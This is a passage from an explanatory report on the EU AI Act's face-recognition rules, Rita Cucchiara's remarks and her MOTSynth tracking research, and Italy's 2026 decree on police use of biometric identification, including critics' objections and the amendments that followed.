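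CINI's president, Ernesto Damiani, replied that compliance could become a competitive advantage. His example was differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one person. A company that offers such protection may win a hospital contract over a careless competitor. This is plausible where customers care about safety and can judge compliance, but less so for products people choose on price. Damiani also wanted universities to help companies comply, which would give more work to universities like CINI's members.

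Others attribute Europe's lag to a lack of money and talent. A 2026 post on an Italian technology-policy mailing list, *Re: Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, argues that a few American and Chinese companies set the direction of research because they invest heavily in computing and can attract talent. At Trento, Resta supported the Act but said it must not hold back innovation and that Europe had to invest massively in a few ambitious projects. Another panel at the festival also called for larger-scale investment, according to the Provincia autonoma di Trento.

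The timetable favours this second explanation. American companies were well ahead before the Act entered into force in August 2024, and its high-risk rules still do not apply, so those rules can explain little of the present gap. The Act also binds American and Chinese companies that sell in the EU. But investors can react to a law years before it takes effect, and European data-protection rules have applied since 2018. The high-risk rules may still hold back small companies after December 2027.

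Cucchiara agrees with Epifani that investment is too small. She has said so in her own words since 2023, and as rector she talks mainly about salaries and computing power. She is not known to have said that Europe has too many rules, and the Trento paraphrase suggests she thinks the opposite. She has shown some concern about the burden on small companies, but only by signing the open letter, which called for more rules on model makers.

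She also agrees with much of the other explanation, since she blames low pay for the loss of researchers and wants more spending on infrastructure. In the interview remarks quoted here, however, she describes what Italy lacks and does not discuss whether the Act slows innovation, so it would go too far to say that she has ruled out the law as a cause.

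## Face recognition and surveillance in the law, her remarks and her research

Biometric surveillance is the part of the AI Act closest to Cucchiara's research, but she has said very little about it in public. Her one known explicit remark on face recognition is a historical aside from 2022. She is not known to have commented on the decree that has let Italian police use live face recognition since 30 September 2026. Her 2021 book for general readers, *L'intelligenza non è artificiale*, and her recorded talks may contain other remarks.

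### What the Act allows

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a series of numbers, based on features such as the distance between the eyes, and compares it with series already on file. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) explains that the software only calculates how similar two faces are and produces a list of candidates.

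The Act bans the police from identifying people this way in real time in public places, with three exceptions. They may do it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find someone suspected of a crime listed in the Act's Annex II, such as murder, if the maximum sentence is at least four years. *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) describes this as a compromise between the European Parliament, which wanted a total ban, and several member states that wanted more freedom for the police. Except in emergencies, the police need prior authorisation from a judicial or independent authority. Each country decides whether to allow the exceptions.

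Identification after the event is high-risk but legal. Paolucci, who researches constitutional law at Bocconi University, sets out the conditions in Article 26(10) in *Osservazioni sullo schema di decreto legislativo* (2026), her evidence to a committee of the Chamber of Deputies. Police searching for a suspect or a convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Paolucci also points out that "real time" includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by briefly holding back the pictures.

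The Act also bans AI systems that build face databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. It bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons, and treats it as high-risk elsewhere.

For example, a city might install cameras outside its railway station, with software that draws a numbered box around each pedestrian and follows it from frame to frame. The city could learn that 4,000 people crossed the square between eight and nine, and that most avoided one exit. This is not biometric identification, because nobody compares a face with a database, so the Act imposes few if any duties. Data-protection law still covers the footage because it shows recognisable people.

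The police then load a photograph of a named man and ask for an alert when he crosses the square. This counts as a live search even if the alert arrives a minute late. The Act bans the search if they suspect him of stealing a bag, because simple theft is not in Annex II, but allows it if they suspect him of murder, provided that national law permits it and they have authorisation.

Finally, if someone steals a bag on Monday and the police find the theft in the recording on Thursday, they may compare the thief's face with their photo archive without authorisation, because this is an initial identification from a recording of the crime. Once they have a name, they need authorisation to search a month of stored footage for the thief's face. They may not look up everyone else in the square. Like the other high-risk duties, this authorisation rule should apply to the police only from December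 2027. The ban on live identification has applied since February 2025.

### Her remark about airports

In her 2022 article on AI and work, Cucchiara uses face recognition to show how slowly AI moved from the laboratory into use. She writes that some of the theory and modelling of faces was well established by the mid-1990s. A footnote cites FERET, a face recognition programme that the American defence research agency DARPA had funded since 1993. Yet she says that on 11 September 2001 very few airports had systems for the mass screening of passengers, although they could have had them, and that Portland, where terrorists passed the human checks, had none.

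The passage is about adoption. Her mention of human checks may suggest some regret that no machine was there, but she does not say that face recognition would have stopped the attacks, that airports should use it now, or what rules should apply. The passage does not show what she thinks of the Act's limits.

The example is also weaker than it looks, because face recognition can only match faces that are in its database. Neither of the two hijackers who flew from Portland was on an American terrorist watch list. The Act would not allow police to permanently screen everyone in the public areas of a European airport, since its exceptions cover only specific searches and threats.

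Later in the article she welcomes the growing ability to process images from urban cameras, and soon from vehicle sensors, to predict accidents and plan energy use. She does not discuss the privacy of the people in those images, though she calls for privacy protection in her remarks on medical data.

### Tracking people without filming them

Her research record on surveillance is much longer. The CV published by Unimore lists video-surveillance and biometrics projects from 2007 onwards, including BESAFE, under a NATO science programme with Israel, and THIS, a European project she coordinated. From 2020 to 2023 she led the university's part in InSecTT, a European project on the security of infrastructure. In January 2024 she gave a keynote on unsolved problems in human tracking at a surveillance workshop in Hawaii. This record does not show which uses of surveillance she thinks the law should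 permit.

*MOTSynth* (2021), a paper she co-wrote, treats privacy as a central concern, mainly because it makes data hard to collect. Tracking software learns from video in which someone has marked every pedestrian. Marking crowds by hand is slow, and the paper says researchers may not film people without everyone's explicit consent. This slightly overstates EU data-protection law, which allows other legal grounds, but getting consent from a whole crowd is impractical.

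The paper cites DukeMTMC, a dataset for recognising the same person across several cameras, which went offline because of privacy concerns. Cucchiara and four co-authors introduced the dataset in a 2016 paper. Three of the co-authors worked at Duke University, where the filming took place.

For MOTSynth, the researchers used the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which simulates a city and its inhabitants. They placed virtual cameras, planned how the crowds would move, and varied the clothes, bags and hair of the game's 579 pedestrian models to make more than 9,500 different people. They used 384 scenes, a third of them from an earlier project, and recorded each by day and by night in varying weather. The game supplied everyone's exact position, so nobody had to mark pedestrians by hand. The only manual step was setting up the scenes, which took 16 hours. The result was about 1.4 million frames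 with 40 million marked pedestrians.

They then trained standard programs on this material and tested them on real footage of ordinary street crowds (the MOT17 test set) and extremely dense ones (MOT20). The table compares some of the results with those of similar programs trained on real images. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between tasks.

| Task and test set | Trained on real images | Trained on MOTSynth |
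|---|---|---|
| Detecting people, MOT17 | 76.7 | 79.0 |
| Detecting people, MOT20 | 43.7 | 53.9 |
| Recognising the same person again, MOT17 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Tracking people, MOT17 | 53.5 | 56.9 |

The variety of the training images mattered more than their number. With the number held constant, a detector scored 76.8 when trained on images from many different scenes and about 70 when the images came from fewer scenes. A game can easily generate varied scenes, whereas filming in many real places would require new permissions each time.

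The method was weakest at tracking in extremely dense crowds. One tracker scored 43.7 on MOT20 after training only on the game and 56.5 after further training on real footage. *MOTSynth* suggests that the virtual scenes were not crowded enough. All the programs also started from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and only tests on real footage could show whether they worked. The method therefore reduces the need to film strangers but does not remove it.

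It also protects only the people researchers would otherwise have filmed. Software trained on the game can follow real pedestrians in the station square, and police could combine it with face recognition to look for a particular person. The paper does not discuss which uses of such software the law should allow.

### Italy's 2026 decree on police use

On 24 June 2026 the Italian government sent parliament a draft decree on police use of AI (Camera dei deputati, *Atto del Governo n. 418*, 2026). Italy's 2025 AI law had authorised the government to prepare it. In *Relazione per l'audizione*, the lawyer Micozzi distinguishes three kinds of biometric identification in the draft.

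| Article | Purpose | Faces in the database | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Live: preventing serious threats, finding missing people and victims | People the police are looking for | Public prosecutor |
| 13 | Live: finding suspects, fugitives and victims in criminal proceedings | People the police are looking for | Judge |
| 10 | After a crime at a place or event with public-order needs | Everyone who entered | No outside authority |

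Most of the dispute was about Article 10. At a football match, for example, the system would scan every spectator's face at the entrance and link it to the name and seat on the ticket. Magenta reports that the police could keep the data for seven days. If someone then threw a flare, the police could compare that person's face with those on file.

Rome's Olimpico stadium already had a system of this kind, according to the investigative outlet IrpiMedia. The interior ministry suspended it in 2025 after the data-protection authority challenged its use. An earlier test there, in 2014, reportedly covered 22,000 fans. If software wrongly matched one pair of faces in a thousand (a hypothetical rate), comparing one suspect with that crowd would flag about 22 innocent people. At one in a million, it would probably flag none.

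The government argued that collecting the data and recognising people were separate steps, and that recognition would begin only after a crime. Micozzi replied that the intrusion begins when the system turns a face into biometric data and stores it. He suggested keeping ordinary video for a short time and extracting biometric data only for suspects after a crime. His objection is strong, because if no crime occurred at a match, his method would leave no biometric data on file.

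Paolucci objected mainly to the lack of outside control. The draft left the decision to a police officer and listed no qualifying crimes, so even a minor offence would be enough, whereas Italian law allows wiretaps only for certain crimes. The draft copied the Act's exemption for initial identification without limiting it to that stage. It also did not specify how much time must pass before identification stops being live, so the police could in effect choose the weaker safeguards.

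Asked about the decree at the end of July, a European Commission spokesperson restated the ban on live identification. "We do not want artificial intelligence to be used to monitor people's daily movements," the spokesperson said, according to Magenta. In the reported remarks, the spokesperson did not rule on Article 10, which concerns later identification. Italy's data-protection authority wanted the text to say that analysis could begin only after a crime, and found the definition of the places covered too broad. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, said the decree risked allowing mass collection of biometric data.

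The cabinet approved an amended version of the decree on 4 August. Vinciguerra (2026), in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*, describes it as a compromise after a week of conflict between two governing parties, Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia. The new text gave the data-protection authority a stronger role, ruled out a permanent biometric archive and narrowed the use of face recognition after a crime. *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (il Giornale, 2026) adds that the police must delete images after seven days.

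Two objections to live identification remained. Il Post reports that the prosecutor would still authorise preventive searches under Article 8, although Italian law often leaves comparable decisions to a judge because the prosecutor represents one side in a trial. In urgent cases the police could start at once, request authorisation within 24 hours and wait another 24 for an answer, so a search could last almost two days before anyone outside the police approved it. In September Il Sole 24 Ore identified a possible loophole in Article 8(8), which did not make clear when the police could keep images they had collected without the required authorisation.

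The decree took effect on 30 September, according to Zazoom's *Da oggi la Polizia può usare le telecamere IA* (2026). The headline of McConvey (2026), *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, suggests that the police have started using the technology, but the decree's entry into force does not by itself show this. Padella (2026), in *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia*, finds it paradoxical that Brussels was criticising the decree when the 2026 omnibus had already delayed the Act's high-risk duties. Until December 2027, challenges to identification after the event will therefore have to rely mainly on the Italian constitution, human-rights law and data-protection law.

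The decree could also affect university laboratories. Article 4 of the draft allowed the police to work with universities on AI, and Micozzi warned that a university using police data for its own research would need a separate legal basis under data-protection law. This would matter to AImageLab if it joined such a project. Cucchiara is not known to have commented on any part of the decree.
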